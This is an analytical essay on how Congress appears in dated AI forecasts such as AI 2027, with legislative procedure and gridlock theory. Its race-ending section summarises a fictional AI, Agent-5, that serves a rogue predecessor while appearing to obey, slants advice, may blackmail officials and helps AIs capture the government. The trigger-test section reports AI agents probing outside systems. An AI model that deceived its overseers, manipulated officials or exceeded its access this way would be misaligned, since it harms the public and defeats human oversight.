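# How Congress is depicted in dated AI narrative forecasts

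## Dated AI scenarios and the powers of Congress

A dated narrative forecast, or scenario, is a story about future AI development that gives the month or year of each event and that its writers present as plausible or likely. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to an AI that outperforms people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Most of the action takes place inside the company, the White House and the Chinese government.

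The United States Congress, which alone can pass federal laws and approve federal spending, has a small part in this story and in most others like it. It holds hearings, sends letters and subpoenas, and sometimes approves emergency funding, but it passes no law governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that develop them. Readers can check how realistic this is against Congress's public record.

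### What a scenario commits to

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, later read like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. He and his co-authors said their goal for the sequel, *AI 2027*, was predictive accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

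A probability forecast spreads belief over many outcomes, while a story has to pick one course. In a 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo put even odds on a "superhuman coder" by early 2028. A superhuman coder is an AI that does any programming job at an AI company as well as the best engineer, but faster and cheaper. For their story, Kokotajlo and his colleagues picked 2027 because it was their modal year, the most likely one. Their median years, with half the probability on either side, were somewhat later.

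The gap between mode and median matters to anyone grading a scenario. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and no other year more than 15. A story set in 2027 is then the best single choice, but its date has an 80 percent chance of being wrong. Each uncertain detail makes the full story less likely to come true. If a plot has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Whether a single detail proves true or false is therefore only weak evidence for or against the scenario.

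Kokotajlo called scenarios a complement to probability estimates. In his experience, people who write out their expectations in full often find that the expectations contradict each other. Ali Farhadi, who heads the Allen Institute for AI, objected that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. Whether or not he is right about the technology, the political half of the story has its own problem because many of its claims about institutions are implicit. A forecaster who asks whether Congress will pass a frontier AI law by 2028 has to give a number, but a storyteller who never raises the question still implies an answer through the plot.

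*AI 2027* leaves Congress out of two passages where its powers matter. In February 2027 OpenBrain courts the executive branch because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them now", which implies that Congress cannot, though the sentence does not mention it. In August the White House calms the public with job training and unemployment insurance. Congress funds programs of that kind, but the story contains no vote. The tabletop exercises used in developing the scenario may help explain the omission. When Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, described them to Frazier and colleagues, he informally listed the roles as the US government, the AIs and the leading company, without a separate role for Congress.

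### How a bill becomes law

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a real proposal in draft form, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September they had introduced a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that it would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and would displace state laws on AI development for three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages such a bill must pass.

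Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. In the House, the Speaker, who leads the majority party, refers it to the committee or committees that handle its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can work on, so its chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones to take up. The committee may hold a hearing on the bill. The most important step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then decide by majority vote whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

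House majority leaders choose which bills come to the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but needs two-thirds of those voting. Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of thirteen seats, to set the terms of debate. The bill then needs only a simple majority, so a united majority can pass it quickly.

The Senate can take up a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. In the fall of 2026, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed and went to the House (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*).

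The slow way to pass a bill in the Senate is to overcome a filibuster. No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can keep talking, or threaten to. To end debate, 16 senators sign a motion for "cloture", and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If 60 of the 100 senators agree, up to 30 more hours of debate follow, and then a final vote that needs only a simple majority. Supporters may need 60 votes twice, once to begin work on the bill and again to finish it.

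Both chambers must pass the same text of a bill. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass bills in the House but four votes short of cloture in the Senate. With every member voting, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a united Democratic party would still need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. President Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes restrictions on AI companies, so Congress may need to override a veto to impose them.

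A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. Any bill still pending when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and start over.

### Ways around the ordinary route, and powers short of law

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate by simple majority. Its provisions must have a real effect on the budget, so a safety standard for AI models would be hard to pass this way.

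The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the defense policy law that Congress passes every year. Members attach measures to it that might never get floor time alone. Lau and colleagues recount that in November 2026 some members were pushing to add stricter export controls on AI chips. An authorizing law like the NDAA sets up a program or sets its terms, while an appropriation is a separate law that lets the government spend a stated sum. A program can be authorized without ever receiving an appropriation. An emergency appropriation is one that Congress passes outside the normal yearly limits.

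Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Obernolte–Trahan bill's preemption would last three years. In the chapters below, "moratorium" refers to a broader 2025 proposal for a ten-year federal bar on enforcing state AI laws.

Committees can also act without passing anything. They can hold hearings, where witnesses testify and members ask questions. They can send oversight letters, which ask a company or an agency for information or action but have no legal force of their own. They can also issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or hand over documents. Some executive agencies have subpoena power too, which makes headlines about subpoenas confusing. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic received about AI security incidents in October 2026 came from the Federal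 Trade Commission, a consumer protection and antitrust agency.

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defense, also appears often in AI scenarios. It belongs in a list of congressional powers only because Congress passed it, and a President can use it without a new vote.

### Three ways to test a story

**The date test** compares a scenario's claims with events once their dates have passed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) applied it to their own scenario. Their method is to write a concrete trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly on track and at what speed, and adjust the forecast. They found that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on a standard coding benchmark was 74.5 percent by mid-2025, below the forecast of 85 percent, while OpenAI's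 annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

This is the most direct of the three tests, but it reveals almost nothing about Congress so far. The claims that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded concern AI systems, companies and computing power. The main congressional scene in *AI 2027*, in which lawmakers respond to a leak with subpoenas, is set in October 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody can mark it right or wrong. It should be graded "open", as *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard*, a review of a different AI forecast, grades a predicted government AI project whose deadline has not yet passed.

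Before that scene, the story describes no action by Congress from mid-2025 to October 2027. This could be graded as accurate so far, since no frontier AI law has passed, but a writer who leaves Congress out has not clearly predicted that it will do nothing.

The scene may also come later than forecast. It is set in October 2027, 30 months after the scenario came out in April 2025. If progress runs at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 30 months become 46, and the scene moves to about February 2029. By then another Congress would be sitting, and a new President would have just taken office. The new date is rough because the 65 percent figure is based on 2025 alone, but it shows how a modest error about technology can change who holds office in the scene.

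**The trigger test** looks for real events that resemble the one that prompts Congress to act in the story, then checks what Congress did. The trigger in *AI 2027* is a whistleblower who gives *The New York Times* an internal memo warning that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company. September 2026 came fairly close. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that his employers were gambling with people's lives. Several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems, and OpenAI's had reached government websites. At the end of the month, the *Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts these events and how they ended in Congress, where Republican senators blocked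 attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Members of Congress voiced alarm and proposed bills, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, according to the AI Futures Project, the group he runs. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves, and Roll Call found no bill with a critical mass of support. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election.

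A test of this kind can show how Congress reacts to a warning roughly like the one in the story, but how much it proves depends on how closely the two match. The companies disclosed many of the real incidents themselves, whereas the story's AI, which does research better than any human, is secret until the leak. In September 2026, one party also held the White House and both chambers, and an election was weeks away. The weak response is therefore evidence about that Congress, but less reliable evidence about the next one.

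**The base-rate test** estimates how often Congress does the kind of thing a scenario describes, regardless of the particular story. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None that governs frontier AI has become law. This record supports at most a rough percentage. For example, if 40 such bills failed and none passed, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would put the highest plausible success rate at about 7.5 percent per bill.

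That figure assumes 40 independent attempts, but bills are not independent. They compete for the same floor time, face the same opponents and share text, and one law could absorb ten of them. It may be fairer to count whole Congresses, which gives two failures since 2023, too few to rule out much. Base rates are a good guide to what Congress does in ordinary times and which actions are easy for it, since letters and hearings are frequent and statutes are rare. They cannot show what Congress would do after an unprecedented shock, which is what most scenarios describe.

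### One sentence as a checkable claim

In the October 2027 scene of *AI 2027*, Congress "fires off subpoenas at administration officials, OpenBrain executives, and alignment team members". (Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what its developers intend.) This is clear enough as narrative, but as a prediction it doesn't specify who in Congress would act, what would count as fulfilling it, or by when.

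| Element | In the story | In checkable form |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A leaked memo reaches the press | A major news outlet publishes internal evidence that a leading US company's AI is acting against the company's intentions |
| Actor | "Congress" | At least one House or Senate committee or subcommittee |
| Act | Fires off subpoenas | Issues legally binding orders to testify or produce documents; letters, invitations and agency subpoenas do not count |
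| Date | October 2027 | By October 31, 2027, or, in a looser version, within 31 days of publication |
| Threshold | Officials, executives and alignment staff | At least one subpoena to a member of each group, about the safety of that AI |

If no leak of the kind the condition requires occurs by the end of October 2027, the strict claim about the month fails, but the looser claim about how Congress responds to a leak remains untested. The other rows exclude near misses. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas of October 2026 do not count because the commission is not Congress. Promises to investigate, including the one that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, made about the chipmaker Nvidia in November, have not counted so far because a promise is not the required act.

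There are enough such promises that Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The largest change since Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scene is in who controls Congress. In April 2025 the President's party ran every committee, and a subpoena to administration officials would have needed its cooperation. From January 3, 2027 the opposition will control both chambers and therefore the power to subpoena. The October 2027 prediction is now easier to fulfil, and it would not require 60 Senate votes or the President's signature.

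## What the scenarios say Congress does

In *AI 2027*, Congress sends the October 2027 subpoenas, and its members appear in both endings. Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain in a footnote why members of Congress can't stop OpenBrain sooner. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for a national AI project. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published a fictional memo about an economic crisis in 2028, and its readers argued over whether the government would send people money in time.

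### *AI 2027* before the leak

The claim that only the executive branch can stop OpenBrain comes in February 2027. In the footnote to it, Kokotajlo and his colleagues ask why Congress and the courts can't, and answer: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." (POTUS is the President.)

This answer combines several different forecasts about Congress. "Too slow" and "too divided" describe gridlock, where Congress fails to change the law although many members want it changed. Deferential members could pass a law but choose to leave the matter to the President. Members who are out of the loop don't yet know there is anything to regulate. These problems have different remedies. An opposition majority has less reason to defer, and a leak can inform members who are out of the loop, but neither is enough to get a bill past a filibuster.

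The plot of "AI 2027" depends most on Congress not knowing what AI can do. In January 2027 OpenBrain keeps its new model, Agent-2, secret from the public, and about 50 government officials know its capabilities. "AI 2027" places 15 of them in the White House, ten each in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, five in the US AI Safety Institute, and none in Congress. By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of the next model in a briefing, while most politicians still underestimate the pace of progress.

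The footnote also lists favors the White House can do for OpenBrain, such as cutting red tape, helping with security and preempting state laws. Preemption normally requires a federal statute or a regulation issued under one, so OpenBrain may need Congress for that favor.

In July 2027, rival companies, now falling behind, push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain. They fail because the President already supports OpenBrain. No character asks whether Congress could pass the rules without him.

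The chapter on late 2026 describes a 10,000-person protest in Washington and a new Pentagon contract but doesn't mention the midterm elections, so readers never learn which party controls the House or the Senate in 2027. Legislators from "the opposition party" appear in October, but it is unclear whether they run committees or are in the minority.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe their forecast for 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. For those years, they could extend trends in computing power and test scores. Everything Congress does in the story happens after 2026, and no comparable trend supports it.

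### October 2027: subpoenas and a committee

*The New York Times* reports the internal warning about Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model, and cites tests of the model's ability to design bioweapons, persuade people and do most white-collar jobs. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies reply that the United States is in an arms race and has to win it. Congress rejects this argument and issues the subpoenas. Many legislators, especially in the opposition, declare that stopping AI is their top priority. Some worry about jobs, others about dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

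The economic damage so far is modest. AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new jobs, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem.

This is the closest the story comes to gridlock in the strict sense, since many members want to stop AI and no law follows. But the episode takes place within a month, and even a united Congress would struggle to write and pass a law that quickly. The missing law is therefore weak evidence of division and better evidence of the footnote's other criticism, that Congress is too slow. By September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so it would make two more years of progress in the two weeks a subpoena might give it to produce documents.

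The story includes no scene of a congressional hearing. A reader can reasonably infer one, since subpoenas usually lead to testimony, but the story leaves out who complied, what the committees learned and whether anyone introduced a bill.

The White House acts instead, expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an "Oversight Committee" of government officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4, and the story splits into two endings depending on which side wins. The process is much like a congressional hearing followed by a markup, except that it happens in private and the story places no member of Congress on the committee.

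### The race ending: leaders of Congress consult the AI

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's interests while appearing to obey people. By December 2027, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly. Access is expensive and restricted, and almost everyone who has it uses Agent-5 for hours a day. Those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who accept.

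Agent-5 gains influence by slanting its advice and brokering favors. In one example, it tells an official what a senator wants and suggests that working with her might win her support. It may also blackmail a stubborn official if it is very sure it won't get caught. By the end of the year, politics has become friendlier and less partisan.

Gridlock eases because an adviser trusted by all sides can arrange deals among members of Congress, but the members lose their independence in the process. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and his colleagues argue that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The story rests on a fairly ordinary assumption about Congress, that its leaders depend on advice they can't fully check from a source with its own interests.

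By mid-2028, politicians who take Agent-5's advice are unusually generous to people who have lost their livelihoods. This suggests that Congress votes for new spending, but no bill is mentioned in the story. By 2030, the AIs have captured the government so completely that they easily get permission to build in areas where people live.

### The slowdown ending: Congress passes payments

The two endings of *AI 2027* explicitly describe Congress passing only one law, which comes in the ending where the committee votes to slow down. In the fall of 2027, the President and OpenBrain's chief executive promise to take safety seriously, but the public remains angry. Congress then approves a few payments for people who have lost work to AI, which *AI 2027* compares to COVID relief payments. The scenario gives no amount, vote count or exact date.

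The comparison doesn't specify who would get the money. The pandemic payments went to most households below an income limit, whether or not anyone in them had lost a job. Payments for displaced workers would need a rule for who had lost a job to AI, which is harder to write and administer than an income limit.

The trigger also differs from the pandemic's. Unemployment is up by only a point, so Congress seems to be responding more to public anger than to an economic collapse. People in the story can't agree on what is wrong with AI, and money is a plausible response because members can support it without settling whether the problem is jobs, safety or the power of one company.

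The payments may not belong to the future that Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered most likely. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each step, and it does not mention the payments. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point.

Congress next appears in March 2028, during the presidential primaries. The Oversight Committee controls Safer-3, an AI that could be the world's best campaign adviser, and gives both major parties equal access to it. Some committee members act on principle, and all of them know that a colleague could expose an unfair arrangement. They also expect that Congress, the public and the courts "wouldn't react well" if the committee controlled who won the election.

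In this scene Congress influences events without doing anything, because other people fear its reaction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not specify the feared reaction, which could be anything from subpoenas to funding cuts to impeachment. This fear is hard to reconcile with the February 2027 footnote, because if Congress is too slow and divided to matter, a committee that includes the President has little reason to worry about it.

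By September 2028 the role of Congress has become a campaign issue. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the most advanced AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President, who is running to succeed the President, replies that Congress would be much too slow. This mostly satisfies voters, and he wins easily in November. Every House seat and about a third of the Senate would be on the same ballot, but the story covers only the presidential race.

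After that, according to an appendix, a committee member who objected to a power grab might alert Congress, which would probably demand that a more democratic body, perhaps Congress itself, control the AIs. Congress could do little if every AI in government, industry and the military opposed it. But if the committee were split, neither side could use the AIs against the other, and Congress "could wield real influence".

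Kokotajlo and his colleagues would count a transfer of control to Congress as progress, because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, and members who opposed a power grab could stall until the next election. Congress's slowness, a weakness when a company is racing ahead, can therefore protect the public when a few people are trying to take power. The appendix describes it as plausible that a committee would give up its power, and also that it would keep it.

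### What happens without a vote

Much of what the government does in *AI 2027* would ordinarily involve Congress. In some cases the President could plausibly rely on powers Congress has already granted. In others, Congress must have voted, but no vote appears in the story.

Officials use existing powers to create the Oversight Committee, through a 2026 Pentagon contract with OpenBrain. The contract is an "other transaction", a type Congress has exempted from many of the usual purchasing rules. Officials add security requirements to it in February 2027, then mandatory security clearances, and in October the committee itself. Each change needs OpenBrain's agreement but no new law. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they are not at all confident that the government would use this kind of contract and picked it to be concrete.

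The Defense Production Act first appears as a contingency plan in August 2027. In the slowdown ending, the President uses it in November to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent.

The plan works because the rivals cooperate. Their leaders accept token payments and positions in the merged organization, and they don't sue. In a note to the August passage, Kokotajlo and his colleagues predict "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. The story therefore doesn't show how much the statute would let a President do without the companies' consent.

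The government has already used the act to help meet AI's demand for electricity. In April 2026 the President signed a determination under it that classifies transformers, transmission lines and other grid equipment as essential to national defense, as Citrini (2026) reported. Increasing the supply of transformers is a much milder use of the act than closing a company's research program and selling its computers to a competitor.

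Special economic zones go further into areas that Congress controls. In the slowdown ending, the United States announces them in February 2028 so that AI-run robot factories can expand without the usual red tape. The race ending has similar zones in 2028, with AI as the central planner. A President can waive some federal rules where a statute allows it. Lifting others would take an act of Congress, but the story includes no vote on the zones. State and local rules would also apply.

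Both endings also include a major agreement between the United States and China. In the slowdown ending, the two governments agree to a treaty in July 2028 and begin replacing their AI chips. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. Presidents often avoid this vote by making an executive agreement instead, but *AI 2027* calls this one a treaty and never mentions the Senate.

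The slowdown ending leaves out votes that its policies would require, most clearly on basic income. In May 2028 both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job, and by 2029 some people are living on a generous one. Congress would have to appropriate the money for these payments. By then the government also expects to get nearly all its revenue from taxing AI companies, or perhaps from nationalizing them, and a new tax would need a law too. Taken literally, the slowdown ending implies that Congress passes some of the largest economic legislation in American history.

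### *Situational Awareness*: trillions from Congress

Aschenbrenner gave Congress a larger and more willing role. In his forecast, the leading AI companies voluntarily merge into a national project, Congress supplies trillions of dollars, and democratic countries form a coalition. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review that compared his predictions with events, found that none of this had happened by May 21, 2026. The government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project, and export controls had loosened.

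Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions in the same review had come true, gained support or were on track. The contrast suggests that Aschenbrenner understood the technology better than the politics. The evidence isn't conclusive yet, because some of his deadlines run to 2027 or 2028. Congress could still pass an appropriation, but it would have to be enormous and come soon.

Aschenbrenner's forecast also requires Congress to avoid gridlock. A bill to spend trillions on an AI project would need 60 votes in the Senate unless it qualified for reconciliation, and members would have to agree on who got the money and on what terms. In the forecast, they do so within about four years of the essay.

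AI absorbs huge sums in both scenarios, but the money comes from different sources. In *AI 2027*, private investors pay for most of the buildout. OpenBrain's network of data centers has cost $100 billion by late 2025, and worldwide spending on AI computing is $1 trillion in 2026. In the race ending, Wall Street invests trillions in the special economic zones.

Congress has more power over a project that depends on federal money, because members can attach conditions, such as safety tests or reports to committees, and can threaten to withhold next year's funds. When investors pay, Congress has to get a regulation through the full legislative process, over the companies' opposition, to achieve the same result. Congress would therefore have leverage over frontier AI in Aschenbrenner's forecast, even without passing a separate safety law.

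### Citrini's 2028 crisis: would the money come?

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo by Citrini Research and Shah, is about markets more than AI safety. In it, companies begin replacing workers with AI in early 2026. Profits rise, and the companies spend them on more AI. Output looks healthy in the official statistics, but much of it never reaches consumers as wages. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

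Citrini's preface, which OODA Loop reproduces in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay a scenario and "not a prediction". The essay's stated purpose was to prepare readers for "left tail" risks, meaning unlikely but severe bad outcomes. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities attacked the essay for ignoring basic macroeconomics. Any government failure to respond in the story is best read as a warning about what could happen, since Citrini did not claim that it was the most likely outcome.

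Readers raised a point that bears on Congress in an online discussion of the essay. One asked why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, couldn't solve the problem by creating money and getting it to the public. Another replied that what the Fed can do is very different from what it will do. This second reader took Citrini to be describing a case in which stimulus is too small and comes too late, and argued that even a 95 percent chance of a good response would leave a 5 percent chance of disaster.

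Their exchange also covered taxes. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, taxes on wages bring in less just as more people need help. The government then has to tax capital more heavily or borrow, and borrowing may be difficult if the crisis has also damaged the bond market. Taxing capital is normal policy, as the second reader pointed out, but it takes political will. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a tax increase during a crash, in addition to a relief bill.

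Getting money to people would be the easier part. A commenter noted that the IRS already has payment details for a very large share of Americans and ran similar programs during the pandemic: "The hard part is the political will, not the doing." This is a reason to question the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where Congress sends payments after unemployment rises by one percentage point. In Citrini's scenario, unemployment is above 10 percent, and readers still disagreed about whether adequate help would arrive.

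### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | Published | Act of Congress | Story date | Implied assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Provides trillions for a national AI project | By 2027–28 | Emergency money, on a vast scale |
| *AI 2027*, before the split | April 2025 | None; a footnote calls it too slow, divided, deferential and uninformed | February 2027 | Gridlock, deference and ignorance |
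| *AI 2027*, before the split | April 2025 | Issues subpoenas; many members want to stop AI | October 2027 | Hearings without law, by inference |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | April 2025 | Its most powerful members consult Agent-5 | December 2027 | Leaders rely on advice they can't check |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2025 | Passes a few payments for displaced workers | Fall 2027 | Emergency money |
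| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2025 | None; the Oversight Committee fears its reaction | March 2028 | Congress can deter abuses |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2025 | None; a candidate wants it to control AI | September 2028 | Congress is too slow |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | February 2026 | Not specified; one reader infers that stimulus is too small and too late | By June 2028 | Relief depends on political will |

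The most widely shared of the four assumptions is that Congress would provide emergency money. It does so in both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, and the argument over Citrini's memo is about whether it would. But the trillions in *Situational Awareness* would build AI, while the payments in *AI 2027* would compensate people who lost their jobs to it. A Congress that readily passed one might refuse the other, so pandemic relief is weak evidence of whether members would fund a national AI project.

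Fewer scenarios predict a gridlocked Congress than the idea's reputation suggests. The prediction comes mainly from *AI 2027*, where it appears in a footnote and the Vice President later repeats the part about Congress's speed. Readers of Citrini's memo raised a related doubt about relief spending. Aschenbrenner assumed the opposite, at least for spending.

Only *AI 2027* suggests that Congress will hold hearings that produce no law, and only indirectly, because it depicts subpoenas, which normally lead to testimony. Oversight letters have even less support. In *AI 2027* Congress goes straight to subpoenas, and Aschenbrenner's forecast of trillions in spending doesn't depend on letters. Letters are still worth checking against the record because they are among the easiest things for members to do. If committees respond to a real AI crisis with letters, that would be a milder reaction than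 the subpoenas *AI 2027* predicted.

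## What gridlock means and how far it describes Congress on AI

People use "gridlock" for at least four failures. Members may never propose a bill, or they may propose one that most of their colleagues oppose. A majority may favor a bill and still lose to a filibuster, a veto or a leader who keeps it off the floor. Congress may also pass a law too late for it to matter. In this reference the word applies only when many members want a new law, so a blocked majority is the clearest case, and a Congress in which nobody has proposed a bill isn't gridlocked.

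*AI 2027* depends on Congress failing in a different way at each stage. Early in 2027 there is no bill because members don't know what OpenBrain's models can do. When rival companies ask for regulation in July, the President's support for OpenBrain is enough to defeat their request, which makes sense only if most members agree with him or he has the votes to sustain a veto. After the October leak, Congress moves too slowly.

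In the pessimistic reading of Citrini's memo, relief is too small because a large package lacks a majority, and too late because Congress delays. Aschenbrenner's forecast of trillions of dollars for a national project requires Congress to avoid all four failures and approve the money within a few years.

Congress has had no shortage of AI bills since 2023. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, counts 107 that Congress considered in 2024 alone. It is harder to tell whether AI bills lack majority support or have it and are blocked. A bill that never reaches a floor vote leaves no record of how many members would have supported it, and most frontier AI bills have stopped before that point.

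### The pivotal politics model

The standard theory of blocked majorities comes from the political scientist Keith Krehbiel. In *Pivotal Politics*, he argued that the decisive vote on a bill belongs to the member whose support ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the member who gives it a simple majority. He called the members who cast these decisive votes pivots.

In a hypothetical example of the model, the 100 senators are ranked by how strictly they want to regulate AI companies, from senator 1, who wants the least regulation, to senator 100, who wants the most. Current law is at position 20, and a bill's sponsors want a law at about 50, the middle of the Senate. Each senator votes for the bill or current law, whichever is closer to his or her own position. The House in this example has a similar spread of views.

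The sponsors need 60 votes, so they need senators 41 to 100, and senator 41 is the filibuster pivot. She is 21 positions from current law, so she will accept a bill as far as 21 positions on her other side, at 62. A bill at 50 is within that limit and gets past the filibuster.

Now suppose the President prefers current law and vetoes the bill. An override needs the votes of 67 senators, 34 through 100, so senator 34 is the pivot. He is 14 positions from current law, so he accepts nothing above 48. A bill at 50 would fall just short of 67 votes, so the sponsors trim it to 48 and it becomes law over the veto.

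When current law is already near the middle, the same rules produce much smaller changes or none:

| Position of current law | New law if the President will sign any bill | New law if the President vetoes any stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 48 |
| 30 | 50 | 38 |
| 38 | 44 | No change |
| 45 | No change | No change |
| 55 | No change | No change |
| 65 | 55 | 55 |

Political scientists call the range of laws that Congress can't move the gridlock interval. If the President will sign any bill, the interval runs from senator 41's position to senator 60's. Senator 41 rejects anything stricter when the law is already at or above her position. Loosening a law takes the votes of senators 1 to 60, and senator 60 rejects anything looser when the law is at or below his position. If the President vetoes every stricter rule, the interval widens to run from senator 34's position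 to senator 60's.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), Congress passes fewer laws when the interval is wider, and when policy does move, it often moves a long way. The notes give family leave as an example of a bill blocked by an expected veto. President Clinton signed a family leave law in 1993, weeks after replacing President George H. W. Bush, who had vetoed similar bills twice.

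Krehbiel also argued that gridlock is normal even when one party holds the White House and both chambers. The Congress of 2025–26 fits that claim, since Republicans controlled all three and passed no frontier AI law.

### Why the model predicts an AI law

No federal statute governs how companies build or release frontier AI, which looks like position 1 on the scale above. A law that far from the middle should be the easiest kind to change. Senators 26 to 100 are closer to 50 than to 1, so a bill at 50 would get 75 votes, more than enough to override a veto. If the model is right and current law is at 1, Congress should have acted by now.

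The missing factor is most likely a second dispute, over preemption. Suppose that 40 of the 75 senators will vote for a federal standard only if it displaces state laws, the other 35 will vote for one only if it doesn't, and the remaining 25 senators oppose any new federal rule. Neither version would get more than 40 votes, although three-quarters of the Senate wants a federal standard.

These numbers are invented, but Senate Republicans did propose the moratorium in 2025, as part of a budget bill, and the Senate rejected it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write in *The NDAA* that negotiators dropped another preemption proposal from that year's defense bill shortly before it passed, and that the proposal might return in the next defense bill.

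Preemption explains the failure only if the two sides can't compromise, and in principle they can. The Obernolte–Trahan bill, with its three-year limit on preemption, is one attempt. Supporters of state laws may still prefer to wait, since those laws stay in force while Congress argues.

State laws suggest another explanation that doesn't require a second dispute. Basumallik and colleagues note that California and New York have passed transparency requirements for frontier developers. A large company that must follow those rules isn't operating under position 1, even without a federal statute. If state law has moved policy to about position 40 in practice, a President can keep it there by vetoing stricter rules.

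This second explanation implies that weakening the states would make a federal law more likely. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Tech Policy Press's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports. If the task force won its cases, current law would move back toward 1, where the model predicts that Congress acts.

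Foster (2020), in *Anticipating unilateralism*, raised a more basic objection. If members know that the President can act without them, the gridlock interval can't explain why they don't legislate, because those who expect to dislike the President's policy have a reason to pass a compromise first. Foster suggests that members may willingly hand over authority to avoid attacks from voters or interest groups. This explanation doesn't depend on a shortage of votes, and is close to what the footnote in *AI 2027* calls deference.

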